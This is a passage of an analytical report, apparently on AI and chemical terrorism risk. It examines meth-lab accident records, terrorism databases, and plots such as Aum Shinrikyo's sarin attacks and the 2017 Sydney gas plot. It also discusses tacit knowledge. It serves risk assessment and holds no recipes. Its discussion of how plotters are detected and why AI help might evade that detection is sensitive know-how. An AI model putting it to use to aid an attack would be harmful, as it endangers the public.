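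But some accidents stay hidden. In Minnesota in 2004, two men whose camper caught fire while they were making the drug got themselves to hospital, and the fire had burned out before the authorities arrived. The case was hard to miss because one of them died, but with milder burns they might have stayed at home or lied. Burn doctors told the Associated Press about a woman who blamed a toaster for the burns on her face, and about patients who said they had been working on a carburettor at two or three in the morning. After an explosion in the Dutch town of IJsselmuiden, a witness saw two men with burned arms run away, according to Hart van Nederland's *Drugslab ontdekt in Enschede na explosie in IJsselmuiden* (2026). Police arrested two suspects the same day, and the investigation led them to a second laboratory in another town. Without the witness, the burns might not have been recorded or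 the second laboratory found. The simple model leaves out this risk that an accident leads to discovery.

Even a reliable accident rate per laboratory would not give the risk per attempt, because one laboratory may make many batches. If each batch carried a 1% risk of an accident, to use an invented figure, a producer who made 50 batches would have about a 40% chance of at least one accident. A would-be attacker might need only one batch, but it would be his first, and a first batch is probably more dangerous than a fiftieth. Nobody knows how far making fewer batches would offset the attacker's inexperience.

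### Drug producers and would-be attackers

Drug producers differ from would-be attackers in other ways that affect *a*. They have a routine that others have already tested, and they know from the result whether it worked. An attacker may have neither advantage. On the other hand, many producers are also heavy users of the drug, and *Injury associated with methamphetamine use* notes reports that they regularly take risks with dangerous chemicals. A sober and frightened attacker might be more careful. (The picture of the producer as a businessman is mostly wrong for small American laboratories. GAO says their operators usually have low incomes and make the drug for themselves.)

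The difference in products matters more for *b*. A drug producer wants something people can take, so the danger to others comes mainly from fires, fumes and what he leaves lying around. An attacker wants something that hurts people, so a leak could do more harm in the next room than most of the leaks in these records did. It could also do less if he was working with a very small amount, and the drug records are not enough to determine which is more likely.

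Accident records are better evidence about who is nearby when something goes wrong. In the 16-state study, 55% of incidents with a known location took place in private households. Cooper, Rice and colleagues cite an estimate that children are present at a fifth of methamphetamine laboratories. It is unknown whether would-be attackers are as likely to live with children, but the amateurs in these records often had other people around them, which counts against the view that errors mostly hurt the attacker.

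A person working alone may still need an ambulance, and the crew may not know what hazards they face. Of the 67 injured responders in the 1996–1999 study whose equipment was known, 57 wore no protective gear. Firefighters, who usually wore it, had the fewest injuries of any group of responders at the scene.

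## What databases of chemical terrorism count

Nobody in the drug laboratory records was trying to poison people, so those records cannot show how likely an amateur is to complete an attack (*c*) or how many people an attack hurts (*v*). Terrorism databases are the obvious source for both. Researchers at the University of Maryland compile the two most relevant ones from public sources. One (the CBRN database) covers plots and attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials, and the other, the Global Terrorism Database, covers terrorist attacks with any weapon.

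### The CBRN database

In January 2025 the CBRN database contained 593 events from 1990 to 2024. Binder counts 284 of them as attacks or attempted attacks. In the other 309, police stopped the plotters or the plotters gave up before attempting an attack. Chemicals were involved in 77% of all events and 83.5% of the attacks. The attacks killed at least 546 people and injured at least 5,845, counting only harm from the materials.

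Binder counts 65 attacks known to have killed someone and gives this as 31.3% of the 284, but 65 is 22.9% of 284. Either the percentage or one of the counts may be wrong, since 31.3% would fit 89 fatal attacks out of 284, or 65 out of 208. Public sources don't establish how many people died in 28 of the attacks. Even if all 28 were fatal and none is already among the 65, the fatal share would be 33%, so at least about two-thirds of the attacks killed nobody. About 56% appear to have injured someone.

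### Who carries out the attacks

Formal groups were behind 64% of the events, lone individuals behind 14% and small independent cells behind 8%. The perpetrators of the rest are unknown. At least 122 of the 284 attacks (43%) took place during an active insurgency, in countries such as Iraq, Afghanistan and Syria. Insurgents often have more money and a safer place to work than terrorists do, so their attacks are poor evidence about a lone amateur working at home.

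Binder concludes that the people in these cases "generally lack significant chemical or biological skills or experience", including most of those who managed to carry out an ideological attack. If so, lack of training does not rule out an attack, though it may limit an attacker to simple materials. However, this conclusion is an informed judgement based on thin evidence. A companion database covers 541 individuals, but the education of 393 is unknown. Of the other 148, 105 had at least some university education, and the most common field among people with a known background was medicine. The share with a university education may be high because journalists are more likely to mention a degree than the lack of one. Most degrees also do not teach people how to make poisons.

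Most of the lone attackers in the companion database, 136 of 184, had criminal rather than terrorist motives. The CBRN database leaves out purely criminal cases, so Binder's team started a separate database for them. It has 71 events so far, mostly from 2014 to 2023, and individuals were responsible for 87% of them. The 71 events killed at least 64 people and injured at least 3,180, more than half the number injured in the much larger CBRN database. The comparison is not quite fair, because the team added some older cases for being noteworthy.

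Binder also found that some of the large casualty counts were unintentional and came from ignorance or indifference. This complicates the view that errors are a barrier, because a novice who misjudges a chemical may hurt either fewer people than he meant to or far more. Errors can therefore raise *v* as well as lower *c*.

### Why the totals disagree

Several groups of medical researchers have counted the chemical attacks in the Global Terrorism Database, mostly to help emergency services prepare. *Characterizing Chemical Terrorism Incidents Collected by the Global Terrorism Database, 1970-2015* (Santos, El Zahran and colleagues, 2019) reported averages per incident, and the totals below are calculated from them. Tin, Pepper and colleagues extended the period to 2018, and *Chemical Agent Use in Terrorist Events* (Tin and Ciottone, 2022) extended it to 2019. The latest count is *Changing patterns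 in chemical terrorism 1970–2021* (Castro-Delgado, Campillo Palma and colleagues, 2025).

| Study | Period | Incidents | Deaths | Injuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Santos and colleagues | 1970–2015 | 292 | about 2,000 | about 15,000 |
| Tin and colleagues | 1970–2018 | 347 | 921 | 13,361 |
| Tin and Ciottone | 1970–2019 | 292 | 284 | 13,267 |
| Castro-Delgado and colleagues | 1970–2021 | 353 | 44 | 996 |

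The deaths fall from about 2,000 to 44 even though the period is longer, which should produce higher totals. *Five Decades of Global Chemical Terror Attacks* (DeLuca, Chai and colleagues, 2020) reports 383 incidents by 2017, more than any study in the table.

The studies' totals differ partly because they filtered the data differently. The database includes borderline cases and lets users remove them. Tin and colleagues left out incidents that met only some of the database's criteria for terrorism, while Tin and Ciottone counted only attacks in which a chemical was the primary weapon. Tin and Ciottone's count has 637 fewer deaths but only 94 fewer injuries, so the two studies must differ over some incidents that killed many people and injured few.

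The databases also differ in which deaths they count. The *Global Terrorism Database Codebook* (2021), published by START, the research centre that runs the database, defines the total as including everyone who died as a direct result of the incident. If a bomb that also spreads a chemical kills ten people with shrapnel, all ten count. The CBRN database would count none of them, because the chemical did not kill them. This difference could matter, since DeLuca and colleagues found that explosive devices delivered the chemical in 21% of attacks.

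A single disputed incident can also change a total. Santos and colleagues report an average of 224 deaths per nerve gas incident, so one incident must have killed at least 224 people. The deadliest nerve gas incident that Castro-Delgado and colleagues list killed 60. A likely explanation is that the higher figure includes the 2013 attack near Damascus, which Western governments blamed on the Syrian government. Santos and colleagues cite a report on the thousands of patients hospitals treated after that attack. The database is supposed to exclude attacks by states, but it keeps doubtful cases and marks them, so one researcher may include an incident that another removes.

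The lowest totals are wrong. Castro-Delgado and colleagues give 44 deaths and 996 injuries for all 353 incidents, but their table includes one incident with 200 deaths and one with 5,500 injuries. The table's "mean" deaths and injuries cannot be averages either. For nerve gas, it lists a mean of 0.68 injuries and a maximum of 5,500, which would require more than 8,000 incidents. The 0.68 matches the share of nerve gas incidents that injured anyone, which the paper's text gives as 68%.

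### What counts as a success

Castro-Delgado and colleagues also report that 77.84% of the incidents were successful. The database's definition of success depends on the type of attack and requires much less than the terrorists getting what they want.

START normally classes a chemical attack as an "unarmed assault", which counts as a success if it injures a victim. An attacker who tried to kill hundreds of people in a railway station but made only one ill would therefore have succeeded. An attack classed as a bombing counts as a success if the bomb goes off, even if nobody breathes in the chemical. An assassination succeeds only if the target dies, so a poisoner who killed ten other people but not the intended target would have failed.

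Binder's summary uses "success" in yet another sense. In one table, the "Success %" column gives the percentage of all recorded events that were attacks or attempts, whether or not anyone was hurt. The figure is 100% for anti-abortion extremists, because all 22 of their events were attacks or attempts, and 9% for right-wing extremists, because only two of their 22 were.

Neither source measures whether an attack was completed. The Global Terrorism Database would normally mark a release in a crowd as a failure if it injured nobody, even though the attack was completed. Binder's table would count a case toward "success" even if police caught the man on his way to the target.

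The high success rate may mean terrorists have become more efficient, as Castro-Delgado and colleagues suggest, but it could also be high because failures rarely make the news. The database does include failed attempts if somebody reported them and the attackers had already set out, so the researchers are only partly right to list the absence of failed attacks as a limitation.

### Injured attackers

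The Global Terrorism Database has separate fields for attackers killed and attackers injured, so in principle it could show how often chemical attackers hurt themselves. However, Castro-Delgado and colleagues report only totals, which include the attackers. Some totals may include only attackers, because START enters the number of dead attackers as the total when the number of dead victims is unknown.

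The more serious problem is that an incident counts only once the attackers are "out the door" and on their way. Planning and acquiring supplies are not enough. If a man poisons himself and two neighbours in his garage the night before an attack, none of the three will appear in the data. The database therefore misses most of the accidents that matter for *a* and *b*, so a low number of injured attackers would not show that the work was safe.

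The CBRN database includes plots that never became attacks, so it could contain a garage accident that police had linked to a plot. But Binder's casualty totals cover only attacks and do not separate attackers from other people. The University of Maryland's public search tool, *Violent Non-State Actor CBRN Event Database Search*, shows only some of the database's 106 variables, and researchers must request the full data.

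### Plots that nobody recorded

In the CBRN database, 48% of events reached an attack or attempt. The database leaves out an unknown number of people who gave up, so this figure is not the chance that an amateur who starts a plot will get that far.

Attacks are easier to count than abandoned plots because they leave victims and a crime scene. Someone who reads about poisons for a month and then loses interest may leave no evidence, so the database's 32 abandoned plots are only those that came to light. Binder thinks it's possible that many people who carried out conventional attacks had first looked into these materials, though this hasn't been demonstrated. If there were one unrecorded plot for every recorded event, the share that reached an attempt would fall from 48% to 24%.

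Differences between countries suggest that many plots are missing. In China, 23 of the 24 recorded events were attacks, but plotters there probably failed or gave up more often than that. Chinese authorities reported 22 of the 24 events, all by one group, in a single year, 1998. Britain has 31 events but is not among the ten countries with the most attacks, so at most nine of its events were attacks. Countries with open courts and a free press probably record more of the plots that failed or were abandoned.

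The American figures have also changed over time. War on the Rocks, a website on defence and foreign policy, published an earlier count from the same research centre that covered 1990 to 2013. It had 88 events in the United States, 47 of them attacks. By 2025 the count had risen to 125 events but only 49 attacks, so the share of attacks fell from 53% to 39%. Either almost none of the later plots led to an attack, or researchers found more old plots that never became attacks.

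Some of the growth in the worldwide count certainly came from adding older cases. *Pick Your POICN* (Binder and Ackerman, 2019) described a predecessor of the CBRN database with 517 events up to 2017. The current database has 76 more, but no year since 2017 has had more than ten, so at most 70 of them can date from 2018 to 2024.

Because of the missing plots, the databases cannot supply the model's *c*, which would require a count of people who handled dangerous material and avoided an accident. The 593 events include plots by people who never obtained any material and omit those by people who obtained it and then quietly gave up.

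### Trends since 1970

The two databases appear to differ on whether chemical terrorism was increasing before 2016. DeLuca and colleagues found that the Global Terrorism Database recorded an average of six chemical attacks a year up to 2011 and 24.9 a year from 2011 to 2017, an increase they link to the war in Syria. In the CBRN database, the number of events has generally declined since about 2000, with temporary increases, including one from 2014 to 2017, when the Islamic State was using chemical weapons.

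The war is probably only part of the explanation. START, the Maryland centre, took over data collection for the Global Terrorism Database from November 2011 and began using software to search far more news articles. It warns that changes in the number of attacks around January 2012 may partly reflect the change in method. DeLuca and colleagues' dividing line is at almost the same date, so some of the fourfold increase may be attacks that the older method would have missed.

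Both databases show a decline since then. Castro-Delgado and colleagues count 32 incidents in 2016 and only three to five a year by 2020 and 2021. In the CBRN database, all attacks since 2021 took place in Ukraine and Russia. The data show no sign of a wave of chatbot-assisted amateurs, but they end too early to say much about AI. The researchers' last round of data collection ended in June 2024, about a year and a half after ChatGPT's release, and some cases become public only years later.

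Even an up-to-date count would be slow to show an effect from AI. If the true average were five events a year, chance alone would produce a year with eight or more about once every seven or eight years. If AI raised the number of plots by half, the increase would be hard to distinguish from chance for several years.

### A few attacks cause most of the harm

Most chemical attacks hurt few people, but a few exceptions raise the averages. Santos and colleagues give averages of 51 injuries and seven deaths per incident. About six of their 292 incidents involved nerve gas, and those six account for roughly two-thirds of both the injuries and the deaths. The other 286 averaged about 18 injuries and two or three deaths. If one of the six was the attack near Damascus, the average for all incidents is even less useful for judging the harm amateurs do.

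The best-known case is the 1995 attack on the Tokyo subway by Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult whose members included trained chemists. *Terrorism-Related Attacks in East Asia from 1970 through 2020* puts the injured at 5,500, which would be 41% of all the injuries that Tin and Ciottone counted worldwide over 50 years. Of the 779 terrorist attacks of all kinds in East Asia, the three with the most casualties were chemical, and no other attack killed or injured more than 200 people in total.

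These figures allow a rough estimate of *v*. Dividing all the deaths and injuries in the CBRN database by its 284 attacks and attempts gives about 22 people per attack. The same calculation for the 48 attacks and attempts in the criminal database gives about 68. Both averages are probably inflated because attacks that mildly hurt only a few people are less likely to be recorded. However, they also include attempts that ended before anything was released, which may make them too low.

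Whether more accidents protect outsiders depends on which average is used for the number of people hurt per attack. With the worked example's value of *b*, more accidents protect outsiders only if *c* exceeds about 2.2% when an attack hurts 22 people, or about 0.7% when it hurts 68. The example's value of *c* for amateurs without AI is 1%, which falls between these thresholds. Neither average reliably indicates how many people a lone amateur would hurt, because the first includes attacks by insurgent armies and the second comes from a small collection in which some cases were chosen because they were unusual.

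## Chemical plots that failed or partly failed

Individual cases include details that the totals leave out, such as how skilled the plotters were and whether an accident, the police or their own doubts stopped them. Six plots since 1990 range from a wealthy Japanese cult's programme to a man alone in a Las Vegas motel. Three involved only ricin, a plant toxin, and are included as comparisons rather than as chemical plots, although the Chemical Weapons Convention also covers ricin. As far as anyone knows, the five smaller plots hurt no outsiders.

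### Aum Shinrikyo, a group of trained people

Aum Shinrikyo was not an amateur group, so its record indicates the most that amateurs might have managed, not what they would typically do. In the mid-1990s it had about 10,000 followers in Japan and more in Russia, and some estimates of its assets reached $1 billion. Its chief chemist, Masami Tsuchiya, had a master's degree in organic chemistry. The cult also had doctors, engineers and a purpose-built plant near Mount Fuji. *Aum Shinrikyo's Nuclear and Chemical Weapons Development Efforts* (Nehorayoff, Ash and Smith, 2016) treats the cult's work as a series of complex engineering projects.

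In June 1994, cult members released sarin, a nerve agent, in the city of Matsumoto, near the homes of judges hearing a case against the cult. The attack killed eight people and injured about 500. That December they murdered a man with another nerve agent. On March 20, 1995, five two-person teams attacked the Tokyo subway during the morning rush hour, as Tucker describes in *Chemical/Biological Terrorism*. In *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists*, Zanders gives the toll as 13 dead and more than 5,500 injured. A fourteenth victim died in 2020.

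The number of injured probably includes many people who went to hospital frightened rather than poisoned. The usual figures for Tokyo and Matsumoto alone add up to about 6,000, which is more than Binder's minimum for all the attacks in the CBRN database. The database must therefore use a lower figure for at least one of these two attacks. Some later reviews put the number of people in Tokyo with clear signs of poisoning at roughly 1,000. They included responders, as about one in ten of the 1,364 fire and ambulance workers sent to the scene developed symptoms, and so did 110 staff at one hospital.

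The cult hurt its own members too. In December 1993, during a failed attempt to kill a rival religious leader, sarin badly poisoned one of the attackers, Tomomitsu Niimi. Leaks at the plant made workers ill, and neighbours complained about fumes, but the programme continued. Niimi recovered, took part in the Matsumoto attack and drove one of the subway attackers to the station in 1995, so his accident delayed him at most. It did not expose the plot, because the cult had its own hospital. An amateur with the same injury would have had to call an ambulance or risk staying at home.

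Bleek, in *CNS Issue Brief*, found that repeated failures did not dissuade Aum from pursuing biological weapons either (included only for comparison). A large organisation can replace an injured worker and pay for another attempt, so Aum's persistence is weak evidence of whether a lone person would carry on after an accident.

Police were slow to trace outsiders' injuries to the cult. After the Matsumoto attack, they suspected a local man who had reported the poisoning and whose wife was among the victims. In January 1995 a newspaper reported chemical traces near the cult's compound, and Aum stopped production and destroyed most of its stock. Less than three months later it attacked the subway, largely to disrupt a police raid it expected. Police raided its sites two days after the attack. In 2018 Japan executed the cult's leader, Shoko Asahara, and 12 other members, including Niimi.

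Aum had money and chemists and planned to kill on the scale of a city, but its chemical attacks killed about two dozen people. That gives some support to people who doubt that amateurs can do much harm, but the programme still poisoned roughly 1,000 people in one morning. In the model, *v*, the number of people an attack hurts, can therefore be very high even when an attack falls far short of its goal.

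The case's implications for people without training are less clear. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, led the multi-year project that produced *Aum Shinrikyo* (2011), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. At its launch, he argued that chemical weapons are more accessible to terrorists than biological ones because "if you're appropriately trained, you follow the recipe" (CNAS, *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat*, 2011). Aum's chemists were trained, but most amateurs are not, and specialists disagree about how far instructions can make up for a lack of training.

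### Two plots with advice from abroad

The brothers behind the 2017 Sydney plot were much closer to ordinary amateurs. Khaled Khayat, 49, had worked as a builder, spray painter, butcher and handyman, and had fought in the Lebanese army when he was young. Mahmoud Khayat, 32, had been a spray painter and meat worker. Nothing in the public account of their lives suggests any training in chemistry. According to *Operation Silves*, which draws on material from their trials, another brother in Syria put them in touch with an Islamic State operative, whom Danish journalists identified as Basil Hassan, an engineering graduate. He coached Khaled over Telegram and commented on photographs of his progress.

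The main plan was to bomb an airliner. The Islamic State mailed the brothers a nearly complete bomb, and with Hassan's coaching they finished it and took it to Sydney Airport on July 15. When an airline employee objected to the amount of hand luggage, Khaled took the bomb back out. The chemical plan, a device to release toxic gas in crowded places such as public transport, had run alongside the bomb plot since May and became the priority after the failure at the airport.

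Khaled received his first chemical instructions on May 6 and first tried to produce the material on July 29, twelve weeks later, in the parking area of Mahmoud's block of flats. He told Hassan he was unsure whether he had done it correctly, and forensic tests later showed that he had not. Police arrested both brothers about an hour after he sent the photographs. Australian authorities had noticed nothing for more than six months, until a foreign intelligence service alerted them three days before the arrests.

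The attempt injured nobody, as the judge acknowledged at sentencing, according to The New Daily's *Sydney brothers jailed over Etihad bomb plot* (2019). Khaled received 40 years in prison and Mahmoud 36.

The two brothers got much further with the bomb, which arrived almost finished, than with the chemical weapon, which they had to make. This fits the view that a novice who gets only advice still faces most of the difficulty, even when an engineer is answering his questions. The comparison is imperfect, though, because the weapons were of different types and the brothers gave the bomb priority for most of the plot.

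A third plan offers rare evidence that danger can put an amateur off, although it involved explosives and so is again only a comparison. Hassan sent Khaled a video about making explosives, and Khaled tried to follow it but decided that the work was too difficult and too dangerous. The judge also attributed his decision at the airport to self-preservation. If better help had made the work feel safe, he might have carried on. But his fear either faded or was not enough to stop him for good. After the airport attempt failed, he returned to the explosives plan, until Hassan told him to put the chemical attack first.

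German police stopped the Castrop-Rauxel plot at an earlier stage. In January 2023 they arrested an Iranian man, whom prosecutors named only as J.J., and his older brother, who was later released. According to IranWire's *Iranian Man Jailed in Germany Over Poison Attack Plot* (2023), J.J. had received instructions for cyanide and ricin and had begun to gather materials. His online conversations with people said to be close to the Islamic State had alerted investigators. A court in Dortmund sentenced him to four years in prison followed by preventive detention, which keeps offenders who are still considered dangerous locked up after their sentence.

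The presiding judge called the instructions "unusable". J.J. had nevertheless acted on them, wasting his effort and hurting nobody, as the view that errors act as a barrier predicts. He was arrested before his next step became clear. He might have given up or gone back to ask for better instructions.

Aussiedlerbote's *Court upholds detention for proposed Islamic toxin assault* reports that the man convicted in the poison case had an earlier conviction, which included attempted murder, for throwing a large branch from a bridge onto a car. It also reports that Germany's Federal Court of Justice upheld the verdict in the poison case and treated the uselessness of the instructions as irrelevant to his guilt. A conviction for a chemical plot therefore doesn't show that the plot could have hurt anyone.

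### Three comparisons involving ricin

In June 2018 police in Cologne arrested a Tunisian man who had produced a small amount of ricin in the block of flats where he lived with his wife and children. *Operation Silves* says he was in contact over Telegram with at least two people suspected of links to the Islamic State, one of whom allegedly advised him on the toxin. A foreign intelligence service had noticed his online purchases and warned Germany. Courts sentenced him to ten years and his wife to eight. He got further than either J.J. or the Khayat brothers, but there is no public report that he or his family fell ill.

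The Gujarat case is still before the courts, so most of the reported details are allegations. News On AIR's *NIA chargesheets doctor, 2 others in ISIS-linked bio-terror plot* (2026) reports that Indian police caught Syed Ahmed Mohiuddin, a doctor from Hyderabad, at a toll plaza in November 2025 with illegal weapons in his car. They arrested two other men the same day. In May 2026 the National Investigation Agency charged all three over an alleged plan for mass poisoning in public places. In August the court refused the doctor bail, according to Chavda's (2026) Gujarati newspaper article *અમદાવાદ* (Ahmedabad).

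Prosecutors say that Mohiuddin set up a laboratory at home and travelled to Gujarat to collect 100,000 rupees, a little over $1,000, to fund the plot. How far he got is uncertain. According to the headline of Chavda's article, police caught him with ricin, but the article doesn't list any among the items seized. It does list three pistols and 30 cartridges, so if the allegations are true, he had conventional weapons whether or not the toxin ever worked.

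Mohiuddin was a doctor, so he was not strictly a novice, though a medical degree does not make someone a chemist. The judge held his profession against him, reasoning that a doctor must know how serious ricin is. That knowledge might also make someone more careful about his own safety, but nothing public shows whether it did here.

The Las Vegas case is the only one of the six in which the maker's own illness seems to have stopped the work. In February 2008 an ambulance took Roger Bergendorff, an unemployed graphic artist, from his motel room to hospital with breathing trouble, and he spent weeks unconscious. Two weeks after he fell ill, a cousin collecting his belongings found ricin in the room. By then it was too late to confirm by test what had poisoned Bergendorff, but his symptoms were consistent with ricin. Seven people who had been in the room, including police officers, went to hospital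 as a precaution, and none was ill.

Bergendorff pleaded guilty to possessing the toxin and received three and a half years in prison. He said he had never meant to use it. Court papers described past thoughts of harming people who had angered him, but prosecutors did not show that he was preparing an attack, so it is doubtful that this was a plot.

### How often injury ended the plot

| Case | Who they were | Furthest stage reached | Who was hurt | What ended it |
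|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aum Shinrikyo | Large cult with trained chemists and money | Several completed attacks | About two dozen dead, well over 1,000 poisoned, including members | Police raids after the Tokyo attack |
| Sydney, 2017 | Two manual workers with an adviser abroad | First attempt to make the material | Nobody | Arrest |
| Castrop-Rauxel, 2023 | One man with instructions from online contacts | Gathering materials | Nobody | Arrest |
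| Cologne, 2018 (toxin) | Married couple with online advice | Toxin made | Nobody reported | Arrest |
| Gujarat, 2025 (toxin, alleged) | Doctor and two others with handlers abroad | Home laboratory | Nobody reported | Arrest |
| Las Vegas, 2008 (toxin) | Unemployed man working alone | Toxin made | Probably the maker | Maker's illness |

Arrests ended four of the six plots before anyone is known to have been hurt. An injury ended a fifth, if Bergendorff was planning an attack. Aum is the only case that belongs under "weak effect", and its effect was weak only compared with what the group intended. No plot in the table ended because the plotters lost interest, although Khaled Khayat set aside one of his three plans for a while.

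These counts are too small to give a rate. Even if the six cases were a random sample, one injury in six would be compatible with a true share anywhere from under 1% to about 64%. These six cases are not a random sample, and the Las Vegas case is well known because the maker fell ill.

The counts also don't measure how dangerous the work was, because the police often stopped it early. J.J. had only begun to gather materials, and Khaled Khayat had made a single attempt. Suppose, for illustration, that each week 5% of the people doing hazardous work have an accident and police arrest 20%. If nothing else stops them, about a fifth of their plots will end in an accident. If police arrest only 5% a week, about half will end in an accident, though the work is just as dangerous. Injuries may therefore be rare because police arrest plotters quickly rather than because the plotters are careful.

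In these cases police work, rather than accidents, did most to protect the public from amateurs, and it often began with a warning from another country. Accidents might have stopped some of the same people later, but with more harm to outsiders, because the work in Sydney and Cologne took place in blocks of flats and Bergendorff kept his toxin in a motel. Like the drug laboratory records, these cases are evidence against the idea that an amateur's mistakes will happen well away from other people.

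#### Getting help exposed some of the plotters

Investigators found J.J. through the conversations in which he sought help. In Cologne, the purchases drew attention. The public record does not establish exactly how foreign intelligence learned of the Sydney plot, but several countries were already looking for the brothers' adviser, and getting help from a wanted man increases the risk of detection.

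If a chatbot replaced him, an intelligence service would have no wanted man to follow, although the company running the chatbot might notice the conversation. In the model, this could raise *c*, the chance that someone who avoids an accident completes an attack, even if the chatbot's advice were no better than his. Suppose police arrest 80 out of 100 such people, and one in 20 of the rest completes an attack. Then *c* is 1%. If police arrest only 60 and the same share of the rest completes an attack, *c* doubles to 2%.

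A human adviser can also be misled. Khaled lied to Hassan about what had happened at the airport, so Hassan planned the next step from a false account of why the last one had failed. A chatbot would depend on honest reports too. A user might find it easier to admit a mistake to a chatbot than to an Islamic State commander, but these cases offer no evidence either way.

### What the famous cases hide

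Some outcomes of a plot are easier to detect than others. An arrest usually leads to a press conference and often to a trial. In Las Vegas, it took two weeks and a visit from a relative to connect Bergendorff's injury with a toxin. If he had recovered within a few days and gone back to his room, his illness might have been recorded as a bad chest infection. Abandoned plots are even harder to find than injuries like his.

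A hypothetical example shows how much this can distort the picture. Suppose that out of 100 plots, police stop 20, injuries end 10 and the plotters abandon the other 70. If every arrest becomes public, but only two of the injuries and two of the abandoned plots do, the public record will contain 24 cases. Arrests will account for 83% of those cases, even though they ended only 20% of the plots. In the CBRN database, abandoned plots make up only about a tenth of those that never reached an attempt, and none of them is as well known as the Sydney or Tokyo cases.

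Court records are also biased, because prosecutors have to prove what the accused intended and did, and have little reason to establish whether a neighbour was ever in danger. Binder's databases do not correct for this, since his team did not interview investigators. Binder thinks that abandoned and otherwise failed plots may reveal more about terrorists' capabilities than successful attacks do, and he calls for more in-depth studies of individual cases. Medical details would be the most useful addition for working out who gets hurt, but public accounts of these plots rarely mention, for example, whether anyone in the household had been ill before the arrest.

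Unusual plots are also more likely to become famous. *Operation Silves* reports up to 24 jihadist plots in Australia between September 2014 and April 2020, seven of which killed or injured people. Most of the plotters had knives or guns. The Sydney plot became famous because it was so unlike the others, and *Operation Silves* describes the chemical part as an outlier among the Islamic State's plots abroad.

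After the Tokyo attack, several senior American politicians and political scientists predicted that terrorists would cause mass casualties with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon within five or ten years, according to *A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019). No terrorist group has since carried out a chemical attack that injured as many people as Aum's. The forecasters expected more groups like Aum, but it was an outlier, a rich cult with its own chemists and hospital. The plotters who followed were mostly people like the Khayat brothers.

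## Earlier partial help from manuals, the internet and homemade bomb-making

Amateurs had partial help long before chatbots. Extremists wrote manuals on making weapons, and from the 1990s they shared instructions through bulletin boards, websites and forums. Like AI help, this material was cheap, incomplete and sometimes wrong. VOX-Pol's *Ideology Alone is Not Enough*, a history of terrorist training, says that much of it was technically imperfect but that it still played a part in several high-profile attacks.

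Most of the evidence about the effects of partial help concerns bombs, which are only an analogy for chemical attacks. But bomb-making has a much longer record than amateur poisoning, and that record includes many people whose own bombs killed them.

### Written technique and practical skill

Michael Kenney, a political scientist who studies how militants learn, uses two Greek words for the kinds of knowledge a terrorist needs. *Techne* is technical knowledge that a writer can break down into explicit steps. *Métis* is practical skill that people develop only by doing. For example, a learner driver can get the rules of the road from a handbook but has to practice merging into fast traffic to learn how to do it.

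Kenney spent five months in Britain and Spain interviewing militants and the officials who pursued them. His *Organizational Learning and Islamic Militancy, Final Report* (2008) concludes that militants learned mostly through hands-on training from other militants. In *Beyond the Internet* (2010), Kenney argues that the internet spreads technical knowledge (techne) well but is much less useful for passing on experience. He thinks this is one likely reason jihadist groups had not used the internet more for training.

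In one example, Kenney compares two British cells. The doctors behind the failed car bombings in London and Glasgow in 2007 were far better educated than the petty criminals who had bombed London's transport system two years earlier. The earlier attack killed 56 people, including the four bombers, according to his National Institute of Justice article, *Organizational Learning and Islamic Militancy* (2010). Formal education was clearly not enough, but comparing two cells can't show what made the difference. Two of the 2005 bombers had trained in Pakistan. Kenney treats that training as a supplement to their familiarity with Britain, but it could equally have been the main reason they succeeded.

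Kenney's métis includes local knowledge as well as skill with materials. Two of the men first chosen as pilots for the September 11 attacks had trained in Afghanistan and fought in Bosnia, yet they struggled even to rent an apartment in California. The men who replaced them had lived in Germany for years. AI may already have made local knowledge easier to get, since a chatbot can help a newcomer write to a landlord.

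Militants need practice to gain practical skill, and Kenney points out that practice exposes them to the police and to suspicious neighbours. It also exposes them to accidents. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the risk of an accident is 20% the first time someone does a hazardous task, 15% the second, 10% the third and 5% the fourth. A person who does it four times has a 42% chance of at least one accident, compared with 20% for someone who does it once. Practice therefore makes the survivors more capable but injures more people. Help that replaced some practice would reduce those injuries and leave more people able to attack.

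### The case for tacit knowledge

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley makes a similar argument about biological weapons programmes in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, which describes several kinds of tacit knowledge. Some of it is personal, and people may not be aware they have it, so colleagues can learn it only by working alongside them. Some belongs to a team and tends to disappear when the team breaks up. How an organisation arranges its work can also help or hinder learning.

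The staff at the Soviet anthrax plant in Kazakhstan could not fill the gaps in their knowledge until scientists from the Russian institute that had designed the weapon came to work with them. Adapting the process to the plant then took three more years, and the resulting weapon differed from the original. The written protocols came from a site with different equipment and people, so even accurate instructions needed changes that the staff had to work out by experiment.

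This is weaker evidence about an amateur with a toxic chemical. The Soviet staff were trying to produce a living organism in a factory, while someone who wants to hurt the people in one building may need fewer steps and can accept a much worse product. The illegal drug laboratories are a closer comparison for home chemistry. Their operators evidently made the drug despite lacking tacit knowledge, though that lack may have contributed to their injuries.

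The sociologist Harry Collins distinguishes three kinds of tacit knowledge, which helps to separate what AI could teach from what it probably couldn't. Knowledge is weakly tacit if someone could put it into words but nobody has done so for the learner. Somatic knowledge is in the body, like the ability to ride a bicycle, and communal knowledge comes from belonging to a group. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), a proposal for judging who might misuse open-weight models, uses this distinction to rank attackers by skill. A chatbot could supply a lot of weakly tacit knowledge by answering the questions a beginner thinks to ask, but he would still have to practise any bodily skill it explained.

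The same proposal draws on an earlier classification by Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who distinguishes three groups. Novices have only a general education, sub-experts know the theory of a field but have never developed a weapon, and experts know the theory and have developed a weapon. AI might bring a novice closer to a sub-expert's grasp of theory. The novice might then feel ready for hazardous work without the hands-on experience that would make it safer.

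### The Norwegian attacker

The main challenge to this view comes from RAND, an American research organisation. *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025) argues that safety assessments may create a false sense of security when they rely on tacit knowledge as a barrier. Its main example is Anders Behring Breivik, a Norwegian far-right extremist who bombed the government headquarters in Oslo on July 22, 2011, and then attacked a Labour Party youth camp.

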